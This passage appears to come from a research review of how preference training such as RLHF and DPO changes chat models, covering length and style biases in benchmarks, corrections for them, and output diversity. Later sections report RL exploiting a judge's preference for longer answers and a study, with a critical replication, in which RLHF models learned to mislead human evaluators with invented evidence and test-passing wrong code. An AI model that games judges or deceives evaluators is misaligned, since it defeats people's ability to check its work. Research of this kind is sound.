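These findings are compatible with Olmo 3's. Olmo 3's model had apparently learned most of what it could by imitation, so the only new information came from the contrast between better and worse responses. The 4B model first saw the scholars' answers during SFT. The stage that introduces new information is likely to produce most of the gain, regardless of its training method.

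### Fine-tuning on the best of several answers

Best-of-n fine-tuning, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, uses SFT to train a model on the best of $n$ answers it has written to each prompt. It falls between SFT and RLHF because it uses preferences to choose the examples but needs no reinforcement learning or stronger teacher.

The best of $n$ answers beats, on average, a share $n/(n+1)$ of the answers that the model would write to that prompt, as ranked by the reward model. That is 80% for four answers and 89% for eight. Even a model that copied the winners perfectly would not move far from its starting point, since the KL divergence is at most

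$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 1.2 for eight answers and 3.2 for 64, so increasing it further by sampling alone quickly requires many more answers. Developers can instead repeat the process starting from the improved model.

Comparing best-of-n fine-tuning with RLHF, using the same prompts and reward model, would help locate the source of a gain. If the two did equally well, the rejected answers would be unnecessary. Geng and colleagues' model got slightly worse when it trained on its own answers without selection, so any improvement would have to come from the selection. But best-of-n fine-tuning doesn't protect against a biased reward model. If the reward model favors long answers, it will pick them, and SFT will teach the chat model to write them.

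Rejected answers help only if they carry information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyze a method that treats a good example as the preferred answer and a fresh answer from the model itself as the rejected one. They prove that with a simple linear loss, this produces exactly the same average update as SFT. The reason is that a model's probabilities always add up to one, so

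$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

Training a model to make its own typical answers less likely has effects that cancel out on average. Olmo 3's rejected answers were different because they came from a much weaker model and had faults that Olmo 3's own answers mostly lacked.

### When preferences should beat imitation

Swamy and colleagues mainly ask why reinforcement learning should help at all, since a reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses, and the answers a model writes during RLHF contain no new human judgments. They prove that if the reward model and the chat model can represent the same set of preferences, and training finds the best solution, RLHF and DPO give the same result.

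Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. One version learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked them. DPO then trained the model on the best and worst summaries. Both versions had the same number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more text to train on.

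Their preferred explanation starts from the familiar argument that judging is easier than writing, and adds that a model can learn the easier skill from fewer examples. In their maze analogy, a model can learn what a good route is from just some of the routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but to find its own way from anywhere, it must learn the best direction at every point. RLHF learns the simple rule first and then searches only for ways of writing that do well under it, while DPO has to learn how to write directly from the preference pairs.

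Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts that the advantage should shrink when writing a summary is about as hard as judging one, and two tests bore this out. They first cut the task to two-word summaries, which are scarcely harder to write than to judge, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They then went back to full summaries but scored each by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge who knows that summary also knows what to write, and the advantage disappeared.

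If Swamy and colleagues are right, RLHF should help most when answers are long, quality is easy to recognize and preference data are limited. With unlimited data, its advantage should vanish. This complicates Sharma and colleagues' point that GPT-4 can write an answer about as easily as it can compare two. Their point is about the teacher's effort, whereas Swamy and colleagues are concerned with what the student has to learn. Even a teacher that writes easily might pass on more through its judgments if the student needs fewer examples to learn to judge answers than to write them.

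The experiments compare two kinds of preference training, not RLHF with SFT. Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to SFT, but their tests cover only small models and one kind of writing. A simple rule can also be wrong, such as "longer answers are better", so the mechanism that makes RLHF efficient at learning quality could make it equally efficient at learning a judge's biases.

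### Whether better SFT narrows the gap

If preference training mostly makes up for poor SFT, improving SFT should reduce the gain from preference training. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, found the opposite when they reduced the SFT learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They kept the SFT data and DPO settings the same. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

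| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Standard | 5.8 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | Lower | 6.3 | 19.4 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 5.7 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Lower | 6.7 | 21.5 | 14.8 |

The SFT checkpoints improved by a point or less, but the scores after DPO rose by 2.1 and 5.9 points. Wang and colleagues think that large SFT updates move a model too far from its pretrained state, which gives DPO a worse starting point. The models with the standard rate were checkpoints released by another team, so other differences in training may have contributed. The change for Llama-3 is also small enough to be noise.

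They then tried two alternative SFT losses on both models. In all four cases, the model scored slightly lower after SFT than with the usual loss, but slightly higher after DPO. The individual differences are again small, but they suggest that the best-scoring SFT checkpoint isn't always the best starting point for DPO.

Tuning the SFT stage and giving it better answers can therefore have opposite effects on the gain from preference training. A lower SFT learning rate increased the gain, whereas Sharma and colleagues nearly eliminated it by using GPT-4 to write the SFT answers. A developer who plans to use DPO also has good reason to choose the SFT checkpoint that leads to the best final model. If that checkpoint scores lower than the best model SFT alone could produce, the published gain from preference training would look larger than it is.

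## How answers change, and what remains after adjusting for length and format

Preference training usually makes a chat model's answers longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so part of the rise in subjective scores may be due to length alone. Some researchers have tried to remove this effect by adjusting the scores statistically, and others by training models in ways that keep their answers from getting longer. A good part of the gain has often remained, but neither method can fully separate better content from presentation that judges like.

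### Length

Hou and colleagues measured the average answer length for each version of ChatGLM at two model sizes. The table lists these lengths alongside GPT-4's ratings on AlignBench.

| Version | 6B length (tokens) | 6B rating | 32B length (tokens) | 32B rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 255 | 4.58 | 306 | 6.37 |
| DPO | 428 | 4.80 | 411 | 6.68 |
| PPO | 237 | 4.90 | 380 | 6.75 |

Compared with SFT, DPO made the 32B model's answers 34% longer and PPO 24% longer. In the 6B model, DPO lengthened answers by 67% and PPO shortened them by 7%, yet the PPO version had the highest rating, 0.32 above SFT. Its lead over DPO is small enough to be chance, but it improved on SFT with shorter answers, so GPT-4 was evidently not rating answers by length alone.

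Answers typically seem to get longer after DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports increases of 10–40%, and a modified form of DPO that gave answers 7.8–37.9% shorter than ordinary DPO did. But whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the preference data, as Qian's much shorter essays after DPO showed.

### Formatting, tone and hedging

Counts of headings and lists before and after preference training are rarer, and the clearest come from experiments designed to exaggerate formatting, such as Geng and colleagues' test with bold headings. They show that preference training can change formatting drastically, but they don't measure how much it normally does.

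Changes in tone and hedging are even harder to assign to one stage of training. Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison detected some hedging words, such as "However", but it covered SFT and RLHF together. SFT examples usually already have a polite assistant's tone, so preference training probably adjusts that tone more than it creates it.

### Variety

A subjective benchmark normally scores one answer per prompt, so it can't detect when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 7B Olmo 3 models at every stage of training, across 15 tasks. They used another model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between pairs of vectors, so a set of identical answers would score 0.

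Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of final answers, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Measured from the pretrained model, SFT accounts for the larger loss of variety in both versions. The Instruct row is a little misleading, though, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint. That stage raised variety from 38% of the pretrained model's level to 62%, and DPO then removed more than a third of that.

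Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT answers came from only two teachers, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. DPO may have reduced Think's variety so little because there was hardly any left to lose. The two versions also used different preference pairs, so the experiment can't show how much DPO narrows answers in general. Versions trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO kept 93% of the original variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make answers converge.

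Losing variety is partly good, because many of a pretrained model's varied answers are wrong. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss in variety remained on IFEval, but only 38% on MBPP's programming tasks.

Win rates can miss a loss of variety, most clearly in creative writing. A model judge preferred each finished version's stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the 16 stories for each prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9. Think's stories varied more in wording than the pretrained model's, even though they were more alike in meaning. If a class of students all used the same prompt, each would get a better story, but it would be much like everyone else's.

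Length complicates these measurements too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tracks the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. The branching factor shrinks as an answer goes on, even in a pretrained model, and alignment lowers it from the start. A long answer can therefore look more predictable than a short one just because it is longer, so Yang also compares models at matched lengths.

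### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues calculate AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate from a regression fitted to the judge's preferences. For a prompt $x$, with answer $z_m$ from the tested model $m$ and $z_b$ from the opponent $b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $z_m$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

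Here $\sigma$ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

- The model term is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- The length term has a coefficient, $\phi_{m,b}$, for how strongly length affects the judge's choices about this model. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less: an answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's scores 0.76, and one two standard deviations longer scores 0.96. It never exceeds 1.
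- The prompt term allows for some prompts being harder for the opponent than others. The difficulty $\gamma_x$ comes from a regression across all the models on the leaderboard.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average what remains over all the prompts:

$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to a quality term of 0.2 on every prompt, the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and $\phi$ is 1.05. The length term is then $1.05 \times 0.76$, or 0.8, and the raw win rate is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, so length accounted for 18 of the 23 points by which the raw win rate exceeded 50%. A model with the same quality term whose answers were one standard deviation shorter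 than the opponent's would have a length term of −0.8 and a raw win rate of $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%, which the correction would raise to the same 55%.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. Controlling for length narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The detailed answers were then close to the 50% expected if length made no difference, but the concise answers were still 8 points below it, perhaps because they left out something useful. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose length-controlled win rate still rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when it gave more detail.

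The corrected scores also ranked 38 models more like human voters on Chatbot Arena did, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, this improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

### Style control on LMArena

Human votes need a similar correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena added four features to its Bradley–Terry regression: the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of two models, the probability that A wins a vote becomes

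$$\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

where $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Before the final normalization, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The group then ranked models by $\beta$ alone.

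AlpacaEval's regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model, but style control uses the same coefficients for all of them:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win 56% of votes ($\sigma(0.249)$). Lists seem important only when the regression omits length, presumably because longer answers contain more of them.

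Even modest coefficients changed some models' rankings substantially. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT's latest model stayed first.

### Gains that survive correction

The ideal test of RLHF would give raw and corrected scores for both the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained one. Published results tend to include only half of this. InternLM2's AlpacaEval scores, for example, are raw win rates, while Ettinger and colleagues give only length-controlled ones for Olmo 3 Instruct:

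| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

After the correction, DPO still added 21.5 points to the 7B model's score and 27.5 to the 32B model's. In the invented example, raising the quality term by about 1 would produce a similar gain. These gains are large, but without the raw scores we can't tell what share of the original gain the correction removed.

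The length correction is too imprecise to make a small gain convincing. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama-3 8B model trained to follow instructions about length. Its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length requested in the prompts changed. A gain of five or six points might therefore come from a better choice of length, but Olmo 3's gains are several times larger.

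The remaining gains could come partly from other aspects of style. A GPT model judged which answer was better in some of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and AlpacaEval's judge is also a GPT model, so both may favor the same tone or layout.

Dubois and colleagues give raw and corrected scores for many finished models, though not for SFT checkpoints of the same models:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
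|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, with DPO | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Contextual's Mistral, with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

KTO is another method of preference training. Snorkel's entry also had the advantage of generating 16 answers to each prompt and submitting the best. Both small open models were far ahead of GPT-4 by raw win rate, the kind of result Lambert considered impossible. When length was controlled for, they tied with GPT-4.

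After the correction for length, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the benchmark's bias toward longer answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic also use preference training, and their models gained from the correction. So preference training can, but need not, raise scores by making answers longer.

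Singhal and colleagues found less encouraging results when they compared answers of similar length. Between almost none and about half of the gain remained, depending on the dataset. They measured reward rather than win rates and used a much weaker model, so their figures don't contradict Olmo 3's.

### Training that limits length

Developers can also remove the link between length and preference earlier, in the training data. Hou and colleagues sorted ChatGLM's preference pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each bucket, they balanced the number of pairs won by the longer answer with the number won by the shorter one.

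Balancing the data within each length-gap bucket removes patterns that can remain when only the whole dataset is balanced. Suppose the longer answer wins whenever the gap is more than 200 tokens, and the shorter one wins an equal number of pairs in which the gap is under 20. The totals are equal, but a reward model could still learn that much longer answers are better. Narrower buckets remove this pattern more completely.

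ChatGLM-32B's answers still grew by 24% with PPO and 34% with DPO. Hou and colleagues didn't train a version without balancing, so it's unclear how much balancing limited this growth. Balancing also can't remove a preference for qualities that usually take more words, such as detail, and that preference may be legitimate.

Olmo 3's developers set a simpler limit. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept a pair only if the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Preferred answers in their data tended to be longer because the GPT judge favored length in some pairs, and in the others a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model, which wrote less, had written the rejected one. The developers did not apply the limit to mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where longer answers help.

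This filter is weaker than bucket balancing in one respect, because the preferred answer could still be 90 tokens longer in every pair, but it removes the most extreme examples. Training had therefore already discouraged padding in the models with length-controlled scores of 43.3 and 69.7, which makes padding a less likely explanation for their gains.

Ettinger and colleagues tried several limits and chose between the resulting models partly by "vibe tests", in which people tried the models and gave their impressions. The testers preferred the model with shorter answers, although it scored lower on some benchmarks. The team then began reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but made a better impression. Informal trials by a model's own developers are weak evidence, but these suggest that maximizing benchmark scores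 would have given users a model they liked less.

The effect of removing a length limit is clearest in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which collected 351,000 sets of practical instructions from web pages, on subjects from cooking to law. A model receives a goal, a list of resources and a required number of steps, and writes instructions. A judge compares them with the original and looks for any failure that would prevent someone from achieving the goal, such as leaving out a legally required waiting period. The score is the percentage of instructions with no such failure.

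The team used this verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. They added one reward for a correctly numbered list of steps and another for length. If $r$ is the length of the model's answer divided by that of the original, the length reward is

$$R(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r-1| \le 0.2 \\ \exp\!\Big(-5\cdot\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\Big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer 20% longer than the original still earns the full reward, but one 50% longer earns only 0.15. For two models, the team also tried training without the length reward:

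| Model | Score before | After, with length reward | After, without it | Length without it, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 1.53 |

With the length reward, answers stayed within about 1% of the original length on average. Removing that reward nearly doubled the 4B model's apparent gain and almost tripled the 8B model's.

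The extra gain is close to what length alone would predict. In a separate analysis of answers from seven existing models, each additional percentage point of relative length was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing. Applying that rate to the length-controlled scores predicts about 56% for the 4B model's longer answers and 68% for the 8B model's. The actual scores were 54.4% and 67.0%.

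This calculation doesn't show whether the extra words were useful. Chang and colleagues suspect most weren't, because in early experiments they could raise scores by making instructions wordier while trying not to add information. But the judge counts missing cooking times or temperatures as failures, so some of the longer instructions may have been easier to follow.

The gains with the length reward are more convincing. Both Qwen models still improved by 8 to 9 points when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers, so the gains were not limited to the judge used in training. But the experiment isn't a direct test of RLHF after SFT, because both models were already finished chat models and the reward came from a check for failures rather than from preferences. The team describes the runs without the length reward as preliminary, but they show how easily reinforcement learning exploits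 a judge's preference for longer answers, even when the judge is supposed to look only for serious mistakes.

### How correction can mislead

Removing the effect of length can also remove a real improvement. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression may attribute the improvement to length and then subtract it. In the invented example, suppose 0.3 of the length term of 0.8 came from useful detail. A fair win rate would then be $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, but the correction would still give 55%. Rewriting the same answer in different styles isolates style better, provided the content stays the same.

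Adjusting for length can also err in the opposite direction and overrate a model. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the longer ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal lengths. Adding a penalty for large length coefficients, which the benchmark now uses, lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. In principle, a model that cuts its answers short on hard prompts could benefit in the same way.

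Features left out of the regression can still inflate scores. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to LMArena's style control. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

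Tone had a much smaller coefficient than length in the full regression (0.03 for a very positive tone, against 0.24). Much of the apparent advantage of a positive tone may therefore come from the models that tend to write cheerfully, or from the length of their answers. Even a small effect can matter when two models are close, though. If 0.15 of the quality term of 0.2 in the invented example came from a warmer tone, the win rate without it would be only $\sigma(0.05)$, or 51%. Whether to adjust for tone at all depends on whether users are right to value it, which can't be determined by regression.

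A correction that suits one kind of question may not suit another. The *Leaderboard Changelog* from Arena (formerly LMArena) records that its web search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry regression in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons inserted into people's ongoing conversations. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

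## Whether higher subjective scores come with better answers

Controlling for length or tone can make a subjective score fairer, but the score still depends on a judge's opinion. Researchers can also check whether answers have improved by giving the same checkpoints tests with known answers, or by asking people to judge answers that someone has already checked. Such comparisons show that preference training can raise both kinds of score together, but also that a subjective score can rise by more than 20 points while little else improves.

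### Olmo 3 Instruct, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Olmo 3 Instruct after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (subjective) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
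| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
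| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO almost doubled the 7B model's AlpacaEval score and also raised its scores on 13 of 15 verifiable tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following and knowledge. The 32B model improved on 14 of the 15. These gains are much larger than InternLM2's, whose exam scores hardly changed after preference training. AIME scores nearly tripled at both sizes, which a judge's formatting preferences cannot explain.

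Length may still have played a part. Ettinger and colleagues say that MATH and AIME scores tend to rise when a model writes longer answers, and limiting length in their preference data lowered both scores somewhat. DPO may therefore have helped partly by getting the model to write out more of its working. But if the extra working leads to the right answer, the answer is still better.

The last training stage, reinforcement learning after DPO, more than doubled the 32B model's AIME score, from 23.3 to 57.9, but cut its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. This is probably because programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, while a model judge scored only the chat prompts. When the team trained a 7B reasoning model on checkable instructions alone, its IFEval score rose and its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in the other prompts prevented this trade-off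 in the 7B model, but apparently not entirely in the 32B Instruct model.

DPO had mixed effects on precise instruction following. It barely changed the Instruct models' IFEval scores, but it raised their IFBench scores from 27.4 to 29.3 at 7B and from 29.7 to 36.3 at 32B. It lowered the Think models' scores on both benchmarks at both sizes, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all four scores fell, and InternLM2's IFEval score fell by a larger amount after RLHF. The later reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for meeting every instruction in a prompt, raised the 7B Think model's IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2.

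### Why human feedback can't take the credit

For Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs, the team either had GPT-4.1 choose the better answer or assumed that the stronger model's answer was better, without asking people to compare the answers. In the final stage, the rewards came from programs and a model judge. People wrote many of the prompts, and the team relied partly on informal impressions to decide which checkpoints to keep, but it trained no reward model on human choices.

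The results therefore support preference training as a method, but provide little evidence on whether human preferences are a good thing to train on. Part of the gain may also have come from Qwen3 32B, the stronger model that wrote many of the preferred answers. It scores 84.3 on MATH and 67.9 on AlpacaEval when it answers without reasoning first. After DPO, the 32B Olmo model scored slightly higher on both, at 86.6 and 69.7. The team's earlier test, in which more SFT on the preferred answers made a model worse, suggests that the contrast with bad answers mattered too.

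### Similar win rates from very different data

The same team's choice of preference data shows that a win rate can be a poor guide to the rest of a model's performance. While developing the 7B Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues trained one SFT checkpoint with DPO separately on several datasets and ran nine tests on each resulting model. Their published averages include AlpacaEval, so the last column here averages only the eight verifiable tests.

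| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | Published average | Average without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.8 | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| Older data, from OLMo 2 | 35.2 | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| Updated data with a newer AI judge | 47.5 | 55.4 | 56.4 |
| Updated data with worse rejected answers | 47.0 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Large model's answer against small model's | 46.1 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| The last two combined | 49.8 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

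The updated data came from newer models, with GPT-4.1 replacing GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval score rose by another 12.3 points with the updated data, but the published averages for the older and updated data were almost identical, 55.4 and 55.5, because lower scores on other tests offset the gain. On the eight verifiable tests, the model trained on the updated data averaged 1.7 points less than the one trained on the older data and only 1.0 more than the SFT checkpoint. Its IFEval score was 2.4 points below the SFT checkpoint's.

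AlpacaEval also barely distinguishes the updated data from the combined data that the team finally chose. The gap is 2.3 points, little more than the benchmark's standard error, compared with 5.3 points on the verifiable tests. A model with a win rate in the high forties could therefore have improved at many things, or at almost nothing except producing answers a GPT judge prefers.

Ettinger and colleagues blame the weak results on a lack of contrast between the paired answers. The newer models all wrote good answers, so the preferred one was often not much better than the rejected one. If so, DPO might have learned mostly the judge's taste, although the team didn't test this. Adding answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one more than made up for the loss on the verifiable tests and left the AlpacaEval score about the same.

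AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. A developer who stopped training when AlpacaEval scores levelled off would miss some of the gain in mathematics.

### Scoring qualities separately

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) evaluates accuracy, brevity and safety separately, rather than asking a judge which answer is better overall. It covers an SFT version of LLaMA 7B and versions with several kinds of preference training. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each answer with a reference answer on each quality. The first four rows below give the share of answers that were at least as good as the reference. The last two give the share of dangerous requests that drew a harmful answer.

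| Quality | Prompts | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | AlpacaEval | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| Factuality | Harder instructions | 75.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Conciseness | AlpacaEval | 53.4 | 31.7 | 37.8 |
| Conciseness | Harder instructions | 56.5 | 31.1 | 44.0 |
| Harmful answers | BeaverTails | 57.9 | 12.6 | 31.2 |
| Harmful answers | DataAdvisor | 91.4 | 2.6 | 37.1 |

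DPO made the model much safer and much wordier. It had little effect on factuality for AlpacaEval's prompts, where the 1.4-point gain is well within chance, but the 6.9-point gain on harder instructions is probably real. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the higher win rates in earlier studies may partly reflect changes in style or other qualities, not greater accuracy. Their results fit this explanation, at least for ordinary prompts.

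The safety gain is weaker evidence for preference training than it seems, because the SFT model had seen only general instructions, while the preference data included about 10,800 safety examples. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the data, much like the comparisons in which only preference training used GPT-4. SFT on safe answers might have produced much of the same gain.

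Scores from separate questions still depend on the judge. Human annotators agreed with it on 98.4% of verdicts about harmful answers, but on only 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. "Factuality" here includes completeness, which may favor longer answers. The PPO results are even harder to use, because one table gives PPO a conciseness score of 58.4% on AlpacaEval's prompts and another implies 17.1%. LLaMA 7B is also a very old model, and a newer one might have less room to improve in safety.

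### When people approve of wrong answers

People, like model judges, can be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which is correct if it passes every test in the benchmark.

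The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on examples, then trained them with PPO. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments for this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

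They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written an answer. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, counting only questions both versions of the model got wrong.

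| Task | Rise in approval (points) | False positives after SFT (%) | False positives after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all the extra approval came without more correct answers. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the RLHF version. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF version's code and wrote slightly more tests.

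The RLHF models had become better at defending wrong answers. The SFT model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began an argument supporting one answer and ended it supporting the other. The RLHF model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the RLHF program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the SFT program, but the evaluator caught only the SFT program's error.

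### A failed replication

Part of the study, which became a standard warning about RLHF, now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Neither the chat model nor the reward model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so PPO could raise the reward only by making the argument sound better. In the replication, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

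Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using Llama 3.1, full passages for both models and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full passages.

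Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. But they don't mention this in their paper, where they present the setup as standard RLHF. The reply is somewhat persuasive for tasks that raters can't check, because the choices of people who had no time to read the source would give a reward model little training signal in favor of true answers. But this claim is narrower than the original, and it implies that RLHF will mislead people much less where raters can check the answer.

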